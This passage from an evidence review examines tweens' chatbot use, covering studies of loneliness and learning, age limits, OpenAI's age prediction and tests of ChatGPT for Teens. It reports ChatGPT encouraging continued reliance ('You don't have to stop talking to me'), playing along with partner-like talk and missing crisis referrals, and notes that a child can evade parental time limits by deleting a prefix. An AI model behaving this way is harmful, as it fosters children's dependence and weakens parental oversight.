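Results for adults are less clear. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* covers more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, the researchers found that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

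The two results could both be true, with loneliness and chatbot use each increasing the other. The first is weaker because it relies on a single question, which is more sensitive to a person's mood on the day. Both concern social use of chatbots, so they would apply to a tween who talks to a Character.AI character for company but not to one who uses ChatGPT for spelling. They would also apply only if children respond as adults do. Children may not, because most adults have had years to build friendships and most 10-year-olds see their classmates every weekday.

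Following people over time does not rule out every outside cause. A child who moves to a new school might become lonely and start using a chatbot in the same month, and the loneliness might show up first in the survey.

### What children type to chatbots

The effect of a chatbot probably depends on what a child does with it. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (2026), Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and her colleagues analysed what 3,363 young people typed into AI apps on phones and tablets. Their parents had installed Aura, a paid monitoring app, with an optional keyboard that recorded the text. Several of the researchers work for Aura, which has a commercial interest in parents' concern about chatbots.

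The researchers sorted the text by theme, using a language model whose work people then reviewed. They counted each day on which a child used a particular app as one unit, and a single day could have several themes:

| Theme | Share of days |
|---|---|
| Using AI as a tool | 62% |
| Violence | 15% |
| Sexual role-play | 15% |
| General role-play | 9% |
| Romantic role-play | 8% |
| Friend-like conversation | 6% |

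Older adolescents more often used AI as a tool, while violence and sexual or romantic role-play were relatively more common among younger users. That is worrying for tweens, but the percentages are shares of days, not of children. Half of the children used AI apps on four days or fewer and the heaviest user on 247, so a small number of children could account for many of the days with sexual or violent themes.

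The sample included 10- to 12-year-olds but only 98 children recorded as younger than 10. Some of those were probably older people on a shared device, or children whose parents had entered the wrong birth year. Parents who pay for monitoring may also have more reason than other parents to worry about their child. Maheux and colleagues did not measure wellbeing, so their results show what some children do with chatbots but not whether it harms them.

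### Experiments on loneliness and mood

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 active ChatGPT users and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should differ only by chance in everything except the length of the break.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (β = −0.16). The two-week group also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. Researchers usually report β in standard deviations. If these figures are too, two weeks without AI would move a person of average loneliness in the one-day group to about the 46th percentile, a small change.

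Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84.4% of these people, and most did not use it for company. Some wrote that without AI they had asked other people for help with tasks. The study is good evidence that ordinary AI use can make people slightly lonelier, but it isn't conclusive. Everyone knew which group they were in, and people who had given up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more connected and answered accordingly.

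Tweens would benefit in the same way from giving up AI only if they used it often and in place of people. A child who asks ChatGPT instead of her father for homework help might talk to him more without it, but one who uses it to make pictures of dragons with a friend might lose a shared activity. Since only 26% of tweens used AI weekly in their free time, most would have little to give up.

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, a smaller experiment, compared friendly AI chats with journaling and found no such harm. Participants felt no more dependent on AI after the chats (an average score of 2.66) than after journaling (2.61), and their loneliness did not differ either. With only about 50 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

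Of about ten wellbeing measures, only self-esteem differed between the chats and the journal. Ten independent tests at the usual threshold have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* describes a three-week trial in which depressive symptoms fell significantly in two groups that used chatbots, compared with a group that received nothing. One group used a chatbot based on solution-focused brief therapy, which concentrates on practical next steps, and the other used ChatGPT. Part of the improvement may have come from the attention or from expecting to feel better, because the comparison group had no activity in place of the chats.

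Neither experiment focused on tweens. To benefit in the same way, a 10-year-old would have to describe a problem in writing and follow a chatbot's suggestions for weeks, and an adult would have to notice if the child got worse.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on chatbots and wellbeing, treats the evidence for structured therapy chatbots as stronger than that for companion chatbots. Researchers have tested therapy chatbots in more randomised trials, while much of the research on companion chatbots relies on interviews or surveys. The review also treats dependence and loss of human contact as real harms for some users, although nobody has measured how much chatbots cause them across the population.

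The benefits may also be short-lived. In The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, a survey of people aged 13 to 24, many felt some relief soon after using AI, but this did not consistently lead to good experiences over time. Neutral or negative experiences were more common when people used AI instead of other care. People without access to care may have had worse problems to begin with, so the survey can't show that the chatbot caused these experiences. The survey also did not include tweens. They usually depend on a parent to arrange care, so a chatbot might more easily become their only source of help.

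### Experiments on learning

Chatbots can improve a student's work without improving what the student knows. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, who practised maths and then took an exam without AI. During practice, some had only their textbook and notes, others could also use a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, and the rest had a tutoring version that gave hints based on teachers' advice and avoided giving away the answer.

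| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | Baseline | Baseline |
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | About the same |

The students with the plain chatbot probably relied on it for answers and got less practice at solving problems themselves. The tutoring version largely prevented this harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had no AI.

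Common Sense Media described the experiment more favourably in its August 2026 report on schoolwork, writing that chatbots designed as tutors led to higher grades and better retention. Grades were higher only while students had the chatbot. Retention was better than with the plain chatbot but no better than with a textbook.

The experiment did not include tweens. The harm would carry over to them only if they asked for answers, as the older students did, and needed the practice their homework provides. Both seem likely in arithmetic, where a 10-year-old learns long division mostly by doing it. Younger children may also be worse at noticing when they have not understood something. But tweens use AI for schoolwork much less often than teens do, so they have fewer chances to miss practice.

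The chatbots in the experiment used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which should help students who use a chatbot to check their work. But students who copy from it may think even less, because they have less reason to look for errors.

### What teens report about schoolwork

In the August survey, which NORC conducted with 13- to 17-year-olds, 66% of those who used AI for schoolwork agreed that it helped them understand the work and not just finish it faster, and 51% said it made them more successful students. But 39% felt they were missing out on learning when they used AI to complete assignments, and 38% said they came up with fewer ideas of their own.

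Common Sense Media emphasised the negative answers. In its press release, chief executive James P. Steyer said that students "understand that AI threatens learning" but find it too convenient to resist. Only a minority of the teens who used AI for schoolwork reported missing out on learning, and a larger share reported that AI helped them understand.

The press release also said that nearly two-thirds of these teens used AI in ways that "offload critical thinking". This refers to the 63% who got an answer from AI in at least one of three ways:

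- 35% fixed or improved the answer with what they knew
- 31% rewrote it to sound like them
- 25% used it as it was

A teen who corrects a chatbot's answer is still doing some thinking, although less than one who works without one. Many teens (77%) also used AI without asking for the answer, to find ideas, check finished work or get feedback on their own answer, so at least 40% must have used it both ways. When they got stuck, 65% of all the teens first tried to work the problem out themselves or asked another person, while 10% went first to an AI tool.

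Some students may gain more than others. Among teens with a formal school plan for a disability or learning need, 44% had set up or adjusted an AI tool to suit them, compared with 34% of teens without a plan. A student who finds reading difficult might have a chatbot turn a chapter into audio. The survey did not measure whether such changes improved learning.

These answers cannot show that teens have lost skills, because NORC asked for their opinions without testing them. A student may feel that AI explains things well and still fail a test, or may worry about missing out while learning as much as before. NORC also surveyed each teen only once, so there are no earlier results for comparison. To detect a loss, researchers would need to test students' writing or maths without AI, assign some of them to use it for several months, and then test everyone again.

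The youngest teens in the survey were 13, so its results apply to tweens only if younger children use AI for schoolwork in the same way and judge their own learning about as well. Both assumptions are uncertain. For example, a 9-year-old who gets every answer right with ChatGPT's help may think the homework was easy.

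## Age limits, access and product tests

Supreet Mann of Common Sense Media concluded from the October census that age limits do not seem to be working. That is probably right, but not all of the 49% of tweens who had used a chatbot or companion broke a rule. At least one major chatbot has a version for children under 13, and some children use AI through their schools.

### Why the minimum age is usually 13

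The age limit of 13 comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a 1998 US law. A company that aims its service at children, or actually knows that a user is under 13, must get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects the child's personal information. The parent might have to sign a form or use a payment card, because ticking a box is not enough. A chatbot company collects personal information as soon as a user registers an email address, so it must either build a consent system or turn younger children away. OpenAI turns them away, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* found that the company addresses the law only by stating that ChatGPT is not intended for children under 13.

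The law binds companies rather than children, so a 10-year-old who claims to be 14 breaks OpenAI's rules but no federal law. It also gives a general-purpose service little reason to look hard for young children, because the service's duties begin when it knows about them. Congress chose the age of 13 for a law about personal data, long before ChatGPT existed, so the number does not reflect any evidence about when a child can use a chatbot safely.

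### What the companies allow

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18. Google and Anthropic set different age limits.

| Chatbot | Minimum age | Access for under-13s |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13, with a parent's permission until 18 | None directly; in lessons, an adult must do the typing |
| Gemini | 13 for an ordinary account | A separate version, on an account that a parent manages |
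| Claude | 18 | None |

The classroom rule comes from OpenAI's help page *Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?*, which also advises caution with children old enough to use ChatGPT.

OpenAI requires teens to have a parent's permission but does not check for it. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that teens can sign up without involving a parent, choose whether to link their account to a parent's, and undo the link at any time.

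### How a 10-year-old can reach a chatbot

| Route | Does it break a rule? |
|---|---|
| A false birth date | Yes. OpenAI requires accurate information as well as a minimum age |
| ChatGPT without an account | Yes. The minimum age applies to everyone who uses the service |
| A parent's ChatGPT account | Yes. OpenAI also forbids account sharing |
| A supervised account, such as Gemini's for under-13s | No |
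| A school tool | It depends on the product and on who types |
| A chatbot inside another app | It depends on the app's own minimum age |

Some of the rule-breaking is mild. A father who hands his daughter his phone so she can ask ChatGPT about volcanoes has broken OpenAI's terms, though he may think he is supervising her.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the privacy law, has long allowed schools to consent on parents' behalf when a product serves only an educational purpose. A fifth grader can therefore use an approved reading tutor with a built-in chatbot, but a child who types into ordinary ChatGPT during a lesson does break a rule. The teacher can do the typing instead, though the child may still say in a survey that they have used ChatGPT.

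Age rules also vary among apps that include AI. Snapchat, which includes the chatbot My AI, has a minimum age of 13, while a drawing app for young children may offer an AI helper if a parent consents.

The October census cannot show which of these routes a child took, because a child who took any of them could count as having used a chatbot. The June census recorded which devices children used, but a shared family tablet might be signed in to an account with a false birth date, a parent's account or a supervised account. Many 10-year-olds would not know which kind it was, since a parent may have set it up.

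Mann's conclusion could hold even if much of the use was permitted. If a third of the tween users had only used chatbots in permitted ways, about 33% of all tweens would still have broken a limit (two-thirds of 49%). The British device records also support Mann's conclusion, since about a third of 10- to 12-year-olds visited ChatGPT on devices that were not just for school.

An age limit might still reduce use without stopping it. If 13 were a real barrier, use should jump at that age, as children who had waited signed up. In the October census, use rose by about as much between ages 9 and 11 as between 11 and 13, so there is no sign of a jump. This is weak evidence, however. The estimated margin of error for the difference between the two rises, which counts the 11-year-olds' result twice, is:

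√(10.8² + 4 × 11.2² + 10.0²) = 26.8

Even a 20-point jump at age 13 could go undetected in a sample this size. Age limits fail to keep tweens out, but nobody knows how many more would use chatbots without the limits.

### How OpenAI establishes a user's age

The simplest form of age assurance is asking users their age, which a child can defeat by choosing an earlier birth year. When the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers gave ChatGPT invented ages, it never asked them for proof.

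OpenAI added a second method in January 2026, announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Software estimates whether each user is under 18, using signals such as the topics they raise, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an account that seems to belong to a minor stays open but moves to ChatGPT for Teens, a more protective version.

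The software therefore checks whether users are under 18, not whether they are under 13. If it correctly identifies a 10-year-old as a minor, the child gets the teen version and can keep using the chatbot. OpenAI reserves the right to close accounts that break its terms, but its help page describes no separate step for children under 13.

The Decoder reported that the software mistook about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s who use ChatGPT each week would get the adult version. The rate is probably lower for 10-year-olds than for 17-year-olds, whose habits are closer to an adult's.

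The software also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in teen mode who saw the remedy as an invasion of privacy. OpenAI's help page gives no rate for this error, but even a low one would affect many people. If ChatGPT had 900 million adult users and the software took 5% of them for minors, teen mode would hold 45 million adults and 88 million real minors, so a third of the people in it would be adults. OpenAI could catch more children by acting on weaker signals, but this would also put more adults in teen mode.

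Adults who want to leave teen mode can verify their identity through another company, Persona. Depending on the country, they take a live selfie, upload a government ID, or both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. The check requires adults to give up some privacy, but a child who has claimed to be 25 faces it only if the software flags the account as possibly a minor's.

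None of these methods works well on a borrowed account. Once a parent passes Persona's check, OpenAI stops predicting the age of the account's user, so a 10-year-old who later uses that account is harder to detect than one with their own.

### Tests in which adults posed as teenagers

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. They gave every account an age of 13 or over, so the results apply to a 10-year-old only if the child has lied about their age or borrowed an account.

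The testers checked ChatGPT's age prediction using several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT repeated that age in some replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts into teen mode.

That result looks far worse than a 12% error rate, at which the software would miss three accounts in a row only about 0.2% of the time. But the test lasted only a week, and the software uses an account's age and patterns of activity, so it may be slow rather than ineffective. Either way, a child with a false birth date could spend at least a week in the adult version.

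**Crisis replies.** Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The testers ran these on accounts for 13-year-olds, each linked to a parent's account.

| Share of the 201 replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
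| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The Institute stressed that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch, counting the 26% of replies that included none of the three resources. Since 94% of all the replies suggested a trusted adult, at most 6% offered neither a resource nor that suggestion. A 10-year-old may also be more likely to tell a parent than to call a hotline.

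The drop from 77% to 74% could easily be due to chance. If the 201 prompts were a random sample, the margin of error for the difference would be about 8 points. The 10-point fall in hotline referrals only just exceeds its margin of about 9. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two periods, and the Institute acknowledged that it could not separate the effect of any such change from that of teen mode.

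The changes varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. The share of replies about depression that named a hotline fell from 63% before the launch to 3% after. The share fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use.

ChatGPT's replies to the mental health prompts also became about half as long but harder to read. On the matched prompts, their reading level rose from eighth grade to nearly tenth grade, while most 10-year-olds are in fourth or fifth grade.

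**Alerts to parents.** OpenAI offers to notify a linked parent when a teen's chats suggest serious danger. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and openly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. They received no alerts. In tests that ran for weeks, they received four. The Institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

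OpenAI disputed this, saying that most of the testing might have ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story. The company told the Institute that alerts start about three hours after a parent and teen link their accounts. The Institute checked and found that it had linked some accounts for less than three hours and others for longer, but it did not publish how many of each.

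OpenAI's objection weakens the finding considerably. The accounts that produced alerts had long histories, but the testers had also linked them weeks earlier, so either could explain the alerts. Linking new accounts, waiting a day and then repeating the conversations would show which explanation is right. Even if OpenAI is right, parents who link an account during a crisis would get no alerts for the first three hours, and most would not know this.

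With its tutoring feature, Study mode, turned off, ChatGPT completed the homework in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch. It suggested Study mode in 91% of the 80 runs. The testers used only two kinds of assignment, a maths problem set and a history writing task, so the result may not hold for every subject.

OpenAI also promised less friend-like behaviour, but ChatGPT's replies to 168 prompts about development and relationships changed little. When a tester mentioned that friends worried about how much they talked to it, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It refused every direct request for romantic or sexual role-play, but it sometimes played along when a tester spoke to it as they would to a partner.

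### What staged conversations can show

A staged conversation can prove that a chatbot will give a certain reply. It cannot show how many children receive one, which depends on three things:

children affected = children who use the chatbot × share who raise the topic × share who get a bad reply

The tests estimate only how often a chatbot gives neither a resource nor advice to tell an adult, and only for prompts that adults chose. Suppose a million tweens use ChatGPT in a month, 2% of them mention a crisis, and 6% of those get neither response. That would be 1,200 children. If only 0.5% mentioned a crisis, it would be 300. A small percentage can still mean many children, but the number can't be calculated from the tests alone.

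Adult testers may also write differently from children. A tester with a list of prompts keeps going after a refusal, while a 10-year-old might give up, or might hint at a problem too vaguely for a tester to think of trying the same message. The scores are somewhat uncertain because the Institute did not measure how often its reviewers agreed with each other.

The before-and-after comparison is more reliable than the individual percentages because the testers used the same prompts both times. The recorded keyboard text and children's own reports of unsuitable replies are better evidence of ordinary use than the tests are.

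### How the Institute rates products

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets out eight principles, which the Institute grades on a five-level scale: minimal, low, moderate, high and unacceptable risk. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, dated 7 October 2026, gives these grades:

| Principle | ChatGPT's risk grade |
|---|---|
| Keep kids and teens safe | Unacceptable |
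| Put people first | Unacceptable |
| Be effective | High |
| Support human connection | High |
| Use data responsibly | High |
| Be transparent and accountable | High |
| Prioritize fairness | Moderate |
| Be trustworthy | Moderate |

ChatGPT's overall grade was "unacceptable". The Institute bases the overall grade on how severe and how likely each harm is, rather than averaging the eight grades. A severe harm is enough for the worst grade even if it happens infrequently, while a limited harm gets no worse than "moderate" even if it is almost certain.

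The Institute also has "Red Lines", five kinds of extreme harm such as encouraging suicide or the sexual exploitation of minors. It expects a chatbot to recognise at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating, although it generally refused to give harmful instructions.

An "Unacceptable" grade gives great weight to rare disasters, so a product can receive one even if most of its conversations go well. A parent could therefore agree with every test result and still let a 12-year-old use ChatGPT for help with fractions.

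The grade is also some evidence that the Institute does not favour its funders, which include the OpenAI Foundation, though one case cannot prove this.

The most relevant rating for tweens is the "high risk" that Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute gives Gemini's under-13 version. A supervised account may keep a child within the rules, but Common Sense Media does not consider it safe. The grades are not a reliable ranking of products, because the Institute has expanded its tests since it issued the earlier grades.

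### Proposed responses and the objections to them

In June 2026, New York legislators gave final passage to S 9051, a bill to ban AI companion chatbots for minors. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported that the vote was unanimous and that the state attorney general could seek up to $25,000 per violation. The bill still needed the governor's approval.

For tweens, the main weakness of a ban is the difficulty of choosing which chatbots to cover. In the British device records, far more 10- to 12-year-olds visited ChatGPT than Character.AI. A narrow ban on chatbots like Character.AI would leave most of their chatbot use untouched, while a broad ban that included ChatGPT might also take away a homework helper. Companies have an interest in a narrow ban. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were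 trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their main products.

**Mandatory age checks** would make it harder to lie about a birth date, and could distinguish a 10-year-old from a 14-year-old if the law required it. The strongest objection is that everyone would have to prove their age so that children can be identified. Some adults would have to provide a face scan or ID to ask a chatbot for a recipe. A check at sign-up would also miss a child using a parent's account.

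Australia bars under-16s from major social media platforms, and TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reported that Meta had blocked more than 750,000 accounts there. That figure doesn't measure how many children stayed off social media, because some may have opened new accounts or moved to other services. The Australian rule also applies to social media, not chatbots.

**Safer products.** A chatbot designed for children could protect those who will use one anyway. The Institute found that some mental health apps for teens led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of an explicit crisis disclosure, so alerts can be faster than ChatGPT's. But a teen mode may give parents false confidence. A child can escape Study Hours, a tutoring schedule that parents set, by deleting a short prefix from a message. A safer mode also doesn't protect a child whom the company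 mistakes for an adult.

**Guidance by parents and schools.** Ambrose (2026), who writes for a Washington technology think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* for parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose considers bans and age verification ineffective ideas carried over from social media, and warns that they could cut children off from useful tools.

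The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* objected, however, that parental controls do not help most families, because people don't understand them or never turn them on. Parents also cannot supervise use they don't know about, and they report far less chatbot use by their children than the children themselves do. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots and Your Child* suggests alternatives such as National Geographic Kids and Britannica Kids. These are good for reading about a topic, but they cannot explain a child's mistake in a long division problem.

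For 9- to 12-year-olds, the case is strongest for a supervised product that requires real parental consent, provided that independent testers find it safe. Parents then have a legitimate option, and the company knows that the user is a child. Gemini's "high risk" grade suggests that none of the leading chatbots yet meets this standard.

### Laws in progress

The House and Senate disagreed over children's online safety legislation in 2026. The House passed a package of online safety measures by a wide margin on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, which covered addictive design and AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless".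 *US Senate panel advances online child safety bill* (Kimery, 2026) described the Senate measure's future as uncertain.

On 23 June, Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a separate bill that deals directly with chatbots. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) described it as a national framework for child safety, privacy and parental control.

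By November, supporters of online safety laws were hoping to pass them as part of the annual defence bill. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported that a Senate amendment to the bill would let more victims of online child sexual exploitation sue platforms. The amendment would not set a minimum age for chatbots. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

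States have moved faster. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026 and warned that companies would find it difficult to follow differing state rules. California has a companion-chatbot law from 2025 and the broader one that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute expects new California law to make OpenAI turn off personalised advertising and similar settings for teens in the state, who could not turn them back on by themselves. These protections, too, will depend on OpenAI knowing which users are children.
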